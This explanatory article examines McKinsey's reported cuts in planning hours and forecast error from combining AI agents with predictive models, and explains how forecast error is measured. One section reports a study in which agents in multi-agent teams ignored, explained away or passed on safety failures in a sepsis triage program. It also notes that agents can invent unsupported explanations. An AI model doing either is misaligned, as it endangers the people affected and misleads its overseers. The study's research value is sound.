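# McKinsey's report of an 83% cut in business planning hours with AI

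## What did McKinsey report in November 2026?

In November 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey & Company reported that one implementation of AI had cut the people-hours needed for business planning by 83% and forecast errors by about 50%. The implementation combined predictive AI (models that estimate future quantities such as sales) with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). Neither figure is an average across companies.

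Business planning is the recurring work of forecasting demand, revenue and costs and setting budgets, production and other resources to match. In finance, a team called financial planning and analysis (FP&A) prepares budgets and forecasts and explains departures from them. In operations, planners work out how much to make, what to buy and where to keep stock. Many companies try to combine the two. EY's *Autonomous IBP* calls the combined version "integrated business planning", in which demand, supply, finance and operations work to one agreed plan.

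The case probably comes from "Reinventing business planning with agentic AI", a featured article in McKinsey's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* index. In the one-sentence summary there, McKinsey predicts that better forecasting combined with AI agents will make planning more continuous and reduce "the manual work required to turn forecasts into action". The summary gives neither figure, so the match is inferred from the subject. The two figures alone also leave out the company and its industry, the kind of planning, the period McKinsey measured, the earlier process or simple method it used as a baseline, and how it calculated the error. These details matter because an 83% cut in the hours spent on a weekly factory schedule would be a different achievement from the same cut for an annual budget.

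Planning also affects more than the planners' workload. In a report on supply-chain planning, Boston Consulting Group (BCG, 2026) found a strong correlation between how well companies plan and how well they do on service levels, forecast accuracy and inventory management. That is some reason to improve planning, though a well-run company probably plans well and manages inventory well for many of the same reasons. BCG also found that most large companies already have planning software but often fail to get its full value.

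### One planning cycle at a manufacturer

A planning cycle is one round of planning, from gathering data to an approved plan. For example, a company that makes garden pumps and sells them through hardware chains might draw up a new plan every quarter.

The cycle starts with collecting data. A planner asks the sales team for recent orders and upcoming promotions, the factory for its capacity, the purchasing department for the price of motors and freight, and finance for last quarter's results. Much of this data is scattered, and BCG notes that promotion data often exists only in spreadsheets on sales teams' laptops. In BCG's view, planning improves only when someone systematically cleans and makes sense of the most important data, so connecting a planning system to more sources is not enough by itself.

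This stage can take up a large share of a finance team's time. McKinsey's *How AI agents can help FP&A better steer the business* describes a large telecommunications company that relied on more than 1,000 Excel models. This is a different case from the one behind the 83%. The company's FP&A team spent about 70% of its time cleaning data, reconciling inputs, producing reports and doing similar work. McKinsey separately says that teams spent about half their time finding and combining data.

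The pump company then forecasts how many pumps of each model it will sell in each region and month. A simple method would forecast this April's sales by adding a few percent to last April's. A better one would allow for price changes, promotions and the weather. The company uses the sales forecast to estimate its revenue and the motors, shifts and warehouse space it will need, so an error in the forecast affects almost everything else in the plan.

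Then the departments have to reconcile their numbers. Suppose sales expects to sell 12,000 pumps in April, the factory can make 10,500, and finance has budgeted for 9,800. Some of the difference may come from a real disagreement about demand, and some from bookkeeping, if sales counts pumps when a customer orders them and finance counts them when they leave the warehouse. Somebody has to find the cause, usually by emailing people and comparing spreadsheets line by line.

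Reconciling is slow partly because departments see different things at different times. At an auto-parts manufacturer that McKinsey describes, rising freight costs and falling production yield (the share of output that is fit to sell) often showed up in operations before the finance team could work out how much they would reduce profit margins. McKinsey also argues that finance teams can spend too long on this stage. One finance leader complained to the firm that teams put disproportionate effort into immaterial differences while larger problems were already affecting the business. If that is common, managers could cut some of the hours in a planning cycle without AI by agreeing to ignore small discrepancies.

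Once the pump company has one set of numbers, it compares scenarios, such as a wet spring when nobody waters the garden, or a motor supplier delivering three weeks late. For each scenario, a planner has to recalculate stock, revenue and cash. When that means reworking a chain of spreadsheets by hand, a company will stop after two or three scenarios. The telecommunications company also had this problem, because its static forecasting models limited its ability to assess alternatives as the market changed.

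Senior managers then approve a plan, which becomes budgets, production schedules and purchase orders. From then on, a bad forecast costs money, because the company either has unsold pumps sitting in a warehouse or runs out of them in May.

Finally, the company revises the plan, often sooner than it would like. If a hardware chain cancels its promotion in the third week, for example, its April forecast is wrong. At the telecommunications company, mid-cycle changes to targets often led to more rounds of revision, and a forecasting cycle could take six weeks or more. Long cycles seem to be common. BCG wrote in 2024 that an annual plan can take months to build and that each forecast often takes weeks, so it is already out of date when the team finishes it.

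"Continuous" planning is meant to solve this problem. The company would update its forecast whenever important new information came in, instead of waiting for the next quarter. McKinsey says that AI-based forecasting at a global toy manufacturer drew on a broader range of customer and market signals, and that managers adjusted stock, production schedules and distribution before larger imbalances built up. McKinsey gives no figure for the benefit, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show how well it works.

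### What the two figures measure

Predictive AI uses statistical and machine-learning models to estimate future quantities from past data. At the pump company, such a model would take several years of sales, prices and promotions and produce a forecast for April. These models are fairly well established in finance departments. *The future of financial planning is autonomous*, by Bain, another large consultancy, cites a finance professionals' association's finding that 28% of finance teams use some form of machine learning in quarterly planning. Bain adds that the models often need a lot of initial tuning, neatly structured data and technical oversight.

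An AI agent is a system built on a language model (software that has learned to read and write from large amounts of text) that uses tools and data to carry out a task with several steps. An agent at the pump company might open the sales team's spreadsheets, detect that one lists pumps by the dozen, ask an employee to confirm the correction, run the forecasting model and draft a note on why April looks weak. Language models can also convert information that the forecasting model could not otherwise use into variables for a forecast. Bain gives the example of reviews, news and internal messages.

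People-hours are the total working time of everyone involved. Forecast error is the difference between what a company forecast and what happened, usually given as a percentage of the actual amount. If the pump company forecasts sales of 12,000 pumps and sells 10,000, the error is 20%. Halving it would mean missing by 1,000 pumps instead of 2,000. Companies average these errors over many products and months, and the result can vary considerably depending on the formula.

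McKinsey's 83% figure is for working time, so it doesn't mean that a plan which used to take six weeks now takes about one. Suppose that 20 people at the pump company each put 30 hours into the quarterly plan, for a total of 600 hours. An 83% cut would leave 102. If the plan still had to wait for the same monthly management meeting, it might be ready only a few days earlier, or no earlier at all. A company could also finish its plan sooner by having more people work on it at once, without saving any hours.

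McKinsey gives figures for both calendar time and working time at the telecommunications company. Forecasting became three times faster, which would cut a six-week cycle to about two weeks. The company also moved more than 40% of its FP&A capacity away from data gathering and manual reporting. Staff spent that working time on other things, such as questioning assumptions and working with business leaders on prices, so a large saving in hours on one task need not reduce a department's total hours.

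In the same article, McKinsey estimates that agentic AI can make financial planning and analysis (FP&A) 20 to 30% more efficient, which is far below 83%. The two numbers probably cover different things. An FP&A team does more than produce plans, so an 83% cut in one process could amount to a much smaller gain for the whole team. Still, McKinsey's lower general estimate is a reason for caution in applying the 83% figure to an entire finance department.

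McKinsey reported the 83% cut for AI agents and predictive AI combined, so it would be a mistake to credit the agents alone. The two reported figures do not separate the contributions of each. The agents may have mostly saved the hours and the predictive models mostly reduced the errors, but the two can affect each other. Agents that clean the data could make the forecasts more accurate, and more accurate forecasts could reduce the hours people spend correcting them.

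Combinations of this kind are common in planning. McKinsey's *How finance teams are putting AI to work today* describes tools that use predictive analytics and generative AI together to produce reports and run forecasts or scenarios. At the telecommunications company, the agents cleaned the data and used analytical models to build a first forecast, which people then reviewed. Central teams also took over the mechanics of forecasting, and business units began to share standard data structures and forecasting logic, which reduced the reconciliation work between them. Standard data alone presumably accounted for some of the improvement. In the implementation behind the 83% figure, a change in procedures may also have saved hours alongside the software.

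### McKinsey's commercial interest

McKinsey is a management consultancy that companies and governments pay for advice and, increasingly, for help carrying it out. It sells AI work through a division called QuantumBlack, so a finance director who reads about an 83% cut in planning hours is a potential customer. McKinsey's *Artificial Intelligence* presents QuantumBlack alongside the firm's other services, including one for implementation.

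McKinsey openly uses case results to support its methods. It calls its approach to technology projects Rewired, which is also the title of a McKinsey book. In *Lessons from our alliances*, the firm describes how Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, uses AI agents in sales, and calls the project "a powerful proof point" for Rewired. The planning case can likewise support McKinsey's planning work, whether or not the firm built the system itself.

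McKinsey also consistently argues that companies gain most when they redesign their work around AI. The Next Web's *McKinsey's new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* recounts the firm's historical comparison. Many early factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the same machine layout, and the larger gains came later, when owners rearranged the factory. The argument is plausible, and the telecommunications case fits it. It is also convenient for a consultancy, because redesigning a company's planning process is a bigger project than installing software.

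The two figures may still be accurate. McKinsey has access to internal company data that outside researchers rarely see, and it may well have measured the hours carefully. But it sells this service and has good reason to publicise its best results, so an 83% cut is probably nearer the top of the range of results than the middle. EY, BCG and Bain sell similar services, so their estimates of how much AI will improve planning call for the same caution. Their accounts of how planning goes wrong are still useful, because their consultants see a lot of it.

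## How do forecasting models and AI agents share the work of planning?

Planning systems of this kind usually use a numerical model for the forecast and AI agents for the work around it. The agents first collect and clean the data. After the forecast, they explain the results, read documents that the forecasting model can't use, work out scenarios and suggest what to do. People review the plan and decide. Bain describes a similar chain, in which one agent cleans the data, another picks a forecasting model, a third produces the output and a fourth raises alerts or proposes moving money between budgets.

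### Collecting and cleaning the data

At the pump company, an agent would open the files from sales, the factory and purchasing, work out which column holds which quantity, and flag a region whose April sales are missing. Ordinary software can do most of this if the files always arrive in the same format. A language model helps when they don't, for example when a salesperson renames a column or puts the promotion dates in an email.

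This problem is much bigger at large companies. Eaton, a power management company, kept its data in more than 72 enterprise resource planning systems (the software that holds a company's records of orders, stock and payments), covering more than 300 plants and 32 million parts. Eaton connected the systems with Palantir's software, which Bain says let it find material shortages quickly. Bain advises companies to unify their data in this way before adding AI forecasting. At Microsoft, agents now match the financial records for each account in minutes instead of hours.

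Companies can therefore cut most of the hours spent searching, copying and matching. The remaining work is harder to automate because the answer often isn't in any file. An agent may find that the sales and factory figures differ by one large order, but only somebody in sales knows whether the customer intends to buy. Someone also has to check what the agents did to the data.

### Making the first forecast

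A numerical model suits the forecast itself because it learns directly from the company's past sales, whereas a language model has learned mostly from text. The numerical model can also forecast thousands of products with little computation, so the company can test it on past months before relying on it. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. They cite one study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

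*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for deciding how much of a product to order in each period, using 1,320 simulated problems. Each method was scored on its profit as a share of an ideal maximum. When demand varied randomly around a steady level, a standard ordering formula scored 0.80 and a language model alone scored 0.65, partly because the language model sometimes treated random variation as a shift in demand. When demand was trending upward, the language model scored 0.75 and the formula 0.63. But the formula estimated demand from all the past data without accounting for trends, so a better statistical method would probably have narrowed that gap.

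Across all the problems, the best approach was to show the language model the formula's recommendation and let it override the number. This scored 0.54, compared with 0.49 for the language model alone and 0.45 for the formula alone. The scores measure ordering decisions, which depend on more than the forecast, but they support combining the two methods.

By contrast, *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains in which a language model, trained further on past demand, itself forecasts demand for each product in each shop.

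An agent can also choose which forecasting model to use. *Forecast Workflow Bench* (Nagashima, 2026) tested this in 1,251 cases where a language model had to set capacity for electricity supply or London's hire bicycles a day or a week ahead. The language model could use free methods based on past demand or buy forecasts from specialised models. Its score counted both the cost of poor capacity decisions and the price of the forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra bought a few cheap short-range forecasts, and its decisions were about as good as those from always buying a more expensive one, at 2.6% of the forecasting cost. But all eight set-ups with smaller, locally run models did worse than a simple rule based on past demand at the same hour of the day. The contracts were simulated and the cases covered only 16 dates, so the exact figures may not apply to a real business. Even so, the models differed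 enough that a company should test the one it plans to use.

Predictive models can save many hours without agents. Bain describes a consumer products company that used traditional machine learning to cut the time to prepare a revenue forecast from two weeks to two hours. This makes it harder to guess how much of McKinsey's 83% came from the agents. Skilled people still have to choose the data, tune the model and notice when its forecasts get worse.

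### Adjusting the forecast

A forecasting model that uses only past sales can't account for a promotion that a hardware chain cancelled yesterday. Planners usually make such corrections by hand. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel company Trip.com that gives this job to an agent.

A forecasting model first makes a baseline forecast. The agent edits a copy and cannot change the baseline itself. It can multiply, add to or limit the values over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular dates. Its instructions require evidence and a confidence level for every edit, and the software blocks changes to past data or to dates outside the forecast. A planner can therefore see what the agent changed and go back to the original.

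In one test, the system forecast daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route around the 2026 Spring Festival. The baseline forecast continued the pre-holiday level of 842 to 1,449 a day (on a scale that disguises the real numbers). The agent looked up the same holiday in 2025, found much lower sales, and substituted those values day by day. This cut the average error over the holiday from 263% to 33%. The test covers only one route. A planner who remembered the previous year would have made much the same correction, so the agent took over routine work, which is what a company trying to save hours would want.

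It is often best to leave a forecast unadjusted. Baek and colleagues cite an older study of four supply-chain companies in which small manual adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate, while larger ones tended to improve them. The agent in *ReasonCast* (2026) first decides whether to intervene, and if it doesn't, the numerical forecast stays unchanged.

Agents can also read supplier messages, news and reports. If a motor supplier writes that the port is congested, an agent could record the part, the likely delay and the sentence it relied on, for the planner or the forecasting model to use. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reviews earlier work on such systems and concludes that language models organise complex text well, but that predictions are best when statistical models use their output.

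Most of the hours saved here were spent on reading and writing. Bain reports that agents at Microsoft explain why results differ from the plan, build charts and draft the commentary. People still have to judge whether the explanation is right and whether the supplier's "two weeks" is believable.

### Building scenarios and proposing actions

A language model is also a poor choice for calculating a whole production schedule. An optimisation solver, software that searches for the best plan within given limits, is much more reliable. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of OptiGuide, which combines a solver with a language model to answer "what if" questions about supply chains. At the pump company, a planner might ask what happens if the motors arrive three weeks late. The language model would change the delivery date in the solver's inputs, the solver would calculate a new plan,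 and the language model would explain it.

In an example from BCG, a key supplier misses a delivery on a Monday morning. Normally, staff would scramble for another supplier and adjust the forecasts a week later. With agents, BCG says, managers could have a ranked list of options within an hour, including partial shipments and a different production order. The one-hour figure is hypothetical, but BCG also reports that administration costs fell by 40 to 60% at a consumer goods company where agents recommended stock transfers and rush orders.

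Recalculating a scenario by hand can take hours, and automation can eliminate nearly all of that time. The pump company could then compare thirty scenarios instead of three, but someone would have to read them, and managers would still have to choose between, say, paying for air freight and delivering late to a hardware chain.

### Reviewing and deciding

McKinsey says companies adopting these systems are defining which actions the systems can take automatically, which need a more senior decision, and where human review is mandatory. The pump company might let the system reorder screws but require a manager to approve any change to the April production plan.

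Experiments can partly answer how closely people should supervise AI agents. Baek and colleagues had 69 people play an inventory game in a classroom. Participants scored 0.534 when they saw a language model's recommendation and reasons before deciding each order themselves. The score was 0.464 when the model placed the orders and people could only give it guidance every four periods. The model alone scored 0.482 on the same problems.

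People helped most when they made the decisions themselves, for instance by noticing lost orders that the language model had missed. But deciding every order also takes the most human time. Baek and colleagues caution that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the difference.

### The telecommunications company

McKinsey's 2026 article on financial planning shows how these steps can fit together at the telecommunications company with the 1,000 Excel models. This is a separate case from the one behind the 83% figure, and McKinsey does not quantify the company's forecast errors.

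The agents there clean the data, which finance staff check, and build a first forecast for people to review. "Gap closure" agents then identify the main actions that could reduce or remove risks to the financial plan. For example, if the forecast for one region fell 3% short of budget, an agent might suggest changing a price or moving some of the marketing budget, and estimate how much each would recover. Finance staff in the business units assess the shortfalls, question the assumptions and work with business leaders on a response. Managers have used the extra time to change pricing assumptions and move resources between markets before the shortfalls showed up in reported results.

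Forecasting became three times faster over two years, but McKinsey doesn't separate the agents' effect from that of centralising the work and standardising the data. The meetings used to be largely about consolidating and reconciling numbers, and are now more about which actions could close a gap.

The finance teams ran the new system in parallel with the existing human-led process for several cycles before relying on it more heavily. They looked at where the two sets of forecasts differed, refined the assumptions and tracked how accuracy changed.

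The pump company could do the same by having both processes forecast April's sales from the information available on 1 March. It would save both forecasts and compare their errors once April's sales are known. It should do this for several cycles, because a wet spring would favour whichever process happened to give the lower forecast. The people making the old forecast shouldn't see the new one first, or their forecast will move towards it. If the company improves the system during the trial, the fairest comparison uses the months after the last change.

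A parallel run takes extra hours because staff do the work both ways. But it's probably the best test a company can run on itself, and it can measure hours as well as errors. McKinsey doesn't report how many cycles the telecommunications company ran or what the results were, so the case shows a sensible way to test the system but not how well it performed.

### Redesigning the workflow

McKinsey bases its case for redesigning work around AI partly on more than 50 AI agent projects that it led. Drawing on these projects, Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) write in *One year of agentic AI* that organisations often concentrate on the agent and end up with impressive software that doesn't improve the overall work. They recommend mapping the process first, finding where people lose time, and then choosing the technology for each step.

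This is easy to believe for planning. An agent that reconciles sales and finance figures in ten minutes is useful, but the pump company might not need it if both departments counted a sale at the same moment. BCG similarly blames mixed results from planning software on fragmented processes, inconsistent data and unclear decision rights rather than on the technology.

None of this comes from a controlled comparison, and companies willing to redesign a process may be better run in other ways. Companies can also redesign their planning without AI. The toolmaker Hilti replaced fixed annual budgets with three rolling forecasts a year in a redesign that Bain dates to 2006, and people still run its planning.

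Yee and colleagues also warn that agents are often the wrong tool, and that fixed rules, predictive models or a single request to a language model can be more reliable. They suggest fixed rules for repetitive tasks with structured data, predictive or generative AI for forecasting from past data, and agents for work with many steps and highly variable inputs. In tightly standardised work, such as regulatory disclosures, an agent could add more uncertainty than value, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

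By these guidelines, much of a planning cycle doesn't need an agent. A fixed rule can convert pump counts from dozens to single units, and a predictive model can forecast April's sales. An agent is more useful for finding out why two departments disagree, because the cause may be different every month.

### What can go wrong

Bad data is the most common problem. If an agent misreads a spreadsheet and doubles the orders from one region, the forecasting model will forecast too much demand, the solver will schedule too many pumps, and the final plan may still look sound. Yee and colleagues describe a legal-services provider whose document-review system suddenly lost accuracy. Its staff had recorded every step, so they quickly found that some users were submitting lower-quality data. They then improved how they collected data and changed how the system read it.

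Many companies track only the final outcome, which would be especially bad in planning because the outcome may be months away. It is better to test the data each time it passes from one step to the next. At the pump company, the process should check that the total matches the sales ledger and that every region is present, and it should stop if either test fails.

Invented explanations are harder to catch. An agent may write, without evidence, that April looks weak because a competitor cut its prices. Xu and colleagues note that an agent's written reasoning can be coherent and still not support its conclusion, which is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because the true outcome isn't known yet. The usual check is to require evidence that a person can follow. BCG says plans must show their data sources and assumptions. In *Powering supply chain with agentic AI*, McKinsey likewise calls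 for AI that employees can audit.

But a link to real data doesn't prove that the data caused the change. A company should also compare each adjustment with what eventually happened. The system described by Liao and colleagues makes this comparison and saves a note for later forecasts. In a small trial, the forecast error with the notes was 13.2% instead of 12.4% in the second week, and 5.2% instead of 8.0% in the third. That's too little evidence to show that the notes help, but the comparison would reveal an agent whose adjustments keep making forecasts worse.

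Several agents can also share one false assumption. Suppose an agent records that the hardware chain's promotion is going ahead when the chain has cancelled it. The agents that adjust the forecast, build scenarios and propose actions will all rely on that record, and their agreement may look like confirmation. A review by another agent may not help if that agent uses the same record, or if it runs on the same language model and tends to make the same mistakes. Checks from outside the system work better. The company could keep a short list of the assumptions that most affect the plan and have a named person confirm each one with whoever knows. It could also compare the plan with a simple forecast from last year's sales and investigate any large difference.

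Human reviewers can become a weak point too. After forty forecasts that looked fine, a busy planner may approve the next one without reading it. Yee and colleagues describe an insurer that built a tool to take reviewers to the passage behind each AI-generated summary, and report user acceptance near 95%. That figure could mean either that the summaries were right or that people had stopped looking for errors. To tell the difference, a company could put a few known errors into the forecasts awaiting review and count how many the reviewers catch. It could also ask reviewers for their own rough estimate before showing them the forecast.

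### Diffusion of responsibility among agents

When several people see a problem, each may assume that someone else will deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also happens in teams of AI agents.

Researchers gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of agents, with one project manager and eight coders. The manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each coder. All the agents in a team used the same model. The researchers repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually running each set-up about 30 times.

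In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, no program could meet both goals, and the researchers wanted to see which one the agents would give up. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation.

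The teams usually did worse on safety than a single agent using the same model. The table shows how many percentage points lower the average team scored. In the first task, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and in the second, it was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis task | News recommender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
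| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will work safely in a team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues then found that, in the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. These differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents.

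That percentage comes from a statistical analysis of behaviour that the researchers observed but didn't control, so it doesn't prove that the behaviour caused the gap. On the recommender task, the same analysis explained only 16% of the gap, and the result wasn't statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis results but a much weaker one for the recommender results.

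The researchers tried several obvious remedies that didn't work reliably: a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating what the whole system had to achieve and made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This usually brought teams close to the results of a single agent, although on the recommender task it only narrowed the gap for Opus 4.6.

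The researchers also had teams of agents write consulting proposals for ten scenarios, some ethically dubious. Teams using Opus 4.1 scored worse on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their scores above the single agent's. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps, and the other models showed smaller ones.

None of these tasks involved business planning, and the study covered only Claude models. The teams also faced a deliberate conflict between two goals, which differs from an accidental error in a sales forecast. Still, a planning system can divide its work similarly, with one agent cleaning the data, another adjusting the forecast and a third proposing purchases. Each could do its part correctly and the finished plan could still call for more pumps than the warehouse can hold. The study suggests writing down the requirements for the whole plan and giving one agent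 the job of testing the plan against them, with authority to correct any part. The pump company would probably also want a named person to be accountable for the plan.

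## What would an 83% cut in hours and a halved forecast error mean?

Suppose one planning cycle takes 1,000 person-hours, a figure made up for illustration. An 83% cut would leave 170 hours, so the same staff could run about 5.9 cycles (1,000 ÷ 170) in the hours one used to take. A company that plans every quarter could then make a new plan about every two weeks.

The last few percentage points matter a lot here. A 73% cut leaves 270 hours, which is enough for only 3.7 cycles.

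A company could easily overstate its saving by that much if it left out the new work that the AI creates. Somebody has to maintain the forecasting model, repair the agents' data connections when a department changes its files, and check the results. If this takes 100 hours per cycle and the company counts only the old tasks, it will report a saving of 83% when the true saving is 73%.

Checking may well be the largest part of the new work. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) reports an estimate that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent for a customer-service task at a bank. Tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for language models, made up 20 to 25%. The share for oversight could be lower in planning, because a planner who reviews a whole forecast at once might need less time than a bank employee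 who reviews individual enquiries, but the hours spent checking should still be counted.

The total saving also depends on whose hours the company counts. If finance does 600 of the 1,000 hours and other departments do the rest, an 83% cut in finance's hours alone saves 498 hours, or about half the total. These figures also leave out the hours spent building the system. If that took 5,000 hours, the company would need about six planning cycles to recover them at 830 hours saved per cycle, or a year and a half if it plans quarterly.

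### Which hours would have to go

At the telecommunications company McKinsey describes, data work and reporting took up about 70% of the finance team's time. If the same were true of the 1,000-hour cycle, automating all of that work would save 700 hours. To reach an 83% cut, the company would have to save another 130 of the remaining 300 hours, or 43% of the time people spend on analysis and decisions.

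In practice, some data work would remain, such as asking a salesperson whether a large order is real. If that remaining work took 70 hours, the company would have to save 200 of the other 300 hours, or two thirds.

An 83% cut in a whole planning cycle therefore needs further explanation. Data work may have been much more than 70% of the total. If it was 90%, automating 92% of it would be enough. The system may also have taken over much of the analysis, such as building scenarios and drafting explanations. Or people may spend less time discussing the plan, which is an improvement if they used to spend meetings reconciling spreadsheets, but a loss if they used them to catch errors in the forecast.

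### Why the calendar may barely change

*Cycle time in days to prepare the financial forecast*, from the benchmarking organisation APQC, defines cycle time as the time people spend on a process plus the time it spends waiting to move forward. The median company in APQC's data takes 11 calendar days to prepare a financial forecast. According to APQC's *Cycle Time Is a Critical Metric for Strategic Agility*, top performers take 8 days and bottom performers take about twice as long.

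Suppose an 11-day forecast consists of three days of work and eight days of waiting for replies and approval. Cutting the work by 83% without changing the waiting time would shorten the forecast to 8.5 days, a reduction of only 23%.

Waiting can take up even more of a process than that. *Why am I Waiting?* (Lashkevich, Milani and colleagues, 2022) analysed the records of a real manufacturing process and found that work accounted for only 6.81% of the total time. Cutting the work there by 83% would shorten the process by less than 6%. The percentage may be very different in planning than in manufacturing.

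The causes of the waiting are probably more useful to a planner. In that process, 57% of the waiting time fell outside the working hours of whoever had to do the next step. Another 22% came from holding items to process them together, and only 4% from people being busy with earlier work. A plan held until the monthly management meeting is also waiting to be processed in a batch.

AI agents can remove some of this waiting because they can work overnight and start as soon as the data arrives. Calendar time could then fall by more than the 23% in the example. But the plan would still have to wait for the monthly meeting unless the company held it more often or let planners make small changes without it.

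### How companies measure forecast error

Write F for a forecast and A for the actual amount. The error is F − A, so a positive error means that the forecast was too high. As *Error measures*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, explains, errors of +2 and −2 add up to zero even though both forecasts were wrong. Measures of accuracy therefore ignore the sign, which the vertical bars below indicate. For n forecasts, with Σ meaning "the sum of":

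Bias = Σ(F − A) ÷ n

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) = Σ(|F − A| ÷ A) ÷ n

Weighted absolute percentage error = Σ|F − A| ÷ ΣA

Here are invented figures for one month's sales of three pump models, with forecasts from an old and a new system.

| Pump | Actual sales | Old forecast | Old error | New forecast | New error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 100 | 120 | +20 | 110 | +10 |
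| Medium | 80 | 60 | −20 | 70 | −10 |
| Large | 120 | 140 | +20 | 130 | +10 |
| Total | 300 | 320 | +20 | 310 | +10 |

The old forecasts missed by 20 pumps on each of the three models, or 60 out of 300, a weighted error of 20%. The new ones missed by 30 in total, or 10%. The MAPE fell from 20.6% to 10.3%, and the bias fell from +6.7 pumps per model to +3.3.

The two percentage measures nearly agree because the three models sell in similar numbers. Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean ratio over the MAPE*, show that the weighted measure is an average of the percentage errors in which products with higher sales count for more. The MAPE counts every product equally. If the company also forecast sales of six repair kits under the old system and sold two, that 200% error would raise the old MAPE to 65% but the weighted error only to 21%. A company with many slow-selling products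 could halve its MAPE by improving its forecasts for those products, even though they matter least.

Another problem with the MAPE, according to Tofallis in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, is that companies that use it to choose a forecasting method will systematically choose forecasts that are too low. This happens because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but several hundred percent too high. Tofallis also reports that surveys show the MAPE is the most widely used accuracy measure in business.

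*Error measures* illustrates this with a die. The average roll is 3.5, and always forecasting 3.5 gives a MAPE of 71%. Always forecasting 2 lowers the MAPE to 52%, a drop of more than a quarter, even though 2 is a worse forecast for nearly any practical purpose.

Error can even halve while a new bias appears. In another example from the chapter, monthly demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 misses by 1 every month, but the misses cancel out over time. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 misses by only 0.5 but is always too low. A company that ordered exactly what this forecast predicted would be five units short after ten months. A report of a 50% cut in error should also give the bias.

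How much the forecast error fell also depends on whether the company squares its errors, as some measures do to give large misses more weight. If the average squared error halves, its square root, which is closer to a typical miss, falls by only 29%.

Companies often quote accuracy instead, meaning 100% minus the error. Halving a 20% error raises accuracy only from 80% to 90%. Halving a 4% error raises it from 96% to 98%, which the planners may not notice. Halving a 60% error raises it from 40% to 70%, which could change how the company runs its factory. McKinsey's "about 50%" is consistent with any of these.

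### Individual products and totals

For the three pumps together, the old forecast was 320 and the new one was 310, against actual sales of 300. The errors are 6.7% and 3.3%. These are a third of the errors for individual models because the medium pump's low forecast partly offsets the high forecasts for the other two.

If a company measured its old forecast error by product and its new error on total sales, its forecasts would seem much more accurate even if they hadn't improved. This change in measurement alone would reduce the old forecasts' error from 20% to 6.7%. Error differs in a similar way between weekly and annual sales, and between one shop and a whole country.

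More accurate forecasts for individual products may also not produce a more accurate total. Suppose the new system had forecast 110, 90 and 130. The weighted error would still be 10%, half the old figure. But all three forecasts would now be too high, so the total would be 330, and its error would have risen from 6.7% to 10%. This would help the factory, which needs the right parts for each model, but hurt the finance team, which needs total revenue.

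*The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) points out that which level matters most depends on the decisions the forecasts will support. The timing of the forecast matters for the same reason. If the pump company has to order motors eight weeks ahead, it should measure the error of the forecast it had at that point, because even an accurate forecast on 31 March comes too late for motors it ordered in February.

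### What a more accurate forecast is worth

One common way for a company to benefit is by holding less safety stock, the extra inventory it keeps in case it sells more than it forecast. ASCM's *Safety stock*, from a supply-chain management association, explains the usual calculation:

Safety stock = service factor × standard deviation of forecast error × √lead time

The service factor depends on how often the company is willing to run out of stock. It is about 2.05 if the company wants to avoid running out in 98% of ordering cycles, and 1.28 for 90%. The standard deviation measures how widely the errors are spread. The lead time is how long new stock takes to arrive, in the same units of time as the errors. The formula uses its square root because weeks when the forecast is too high partly offset weeks when it is too low, so the error over four weeks is typically only twice the error over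 one.

Suppose the pump company's weekly forecast error has a standard deviation of 200 pumps and new stock takes four weeks to arrive. For 98% service, the company needs 2.05 × 200 × 2 = 820 pumps of safety stock. Halving the standard deviation to 100 would reduce that to 410.

If each pump costs $60 to make, the company frees a one-time $24,600 in cash. If storage, financing and damage cost 20% of the stock's value each year, it also saves $4,920 a year on this model. The company still holds the pumps it expects to sell, so its total inventory falls by less than half. If those pumps average 2,000, the total falls from 2,820 to 2,410, or 15%.

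The company could cut its safety stock by the same amount without improving the forecast, by restocking in one week instead of four (2.05 × 200 × 1 = 410). For some companies that would be easier than halving the error.

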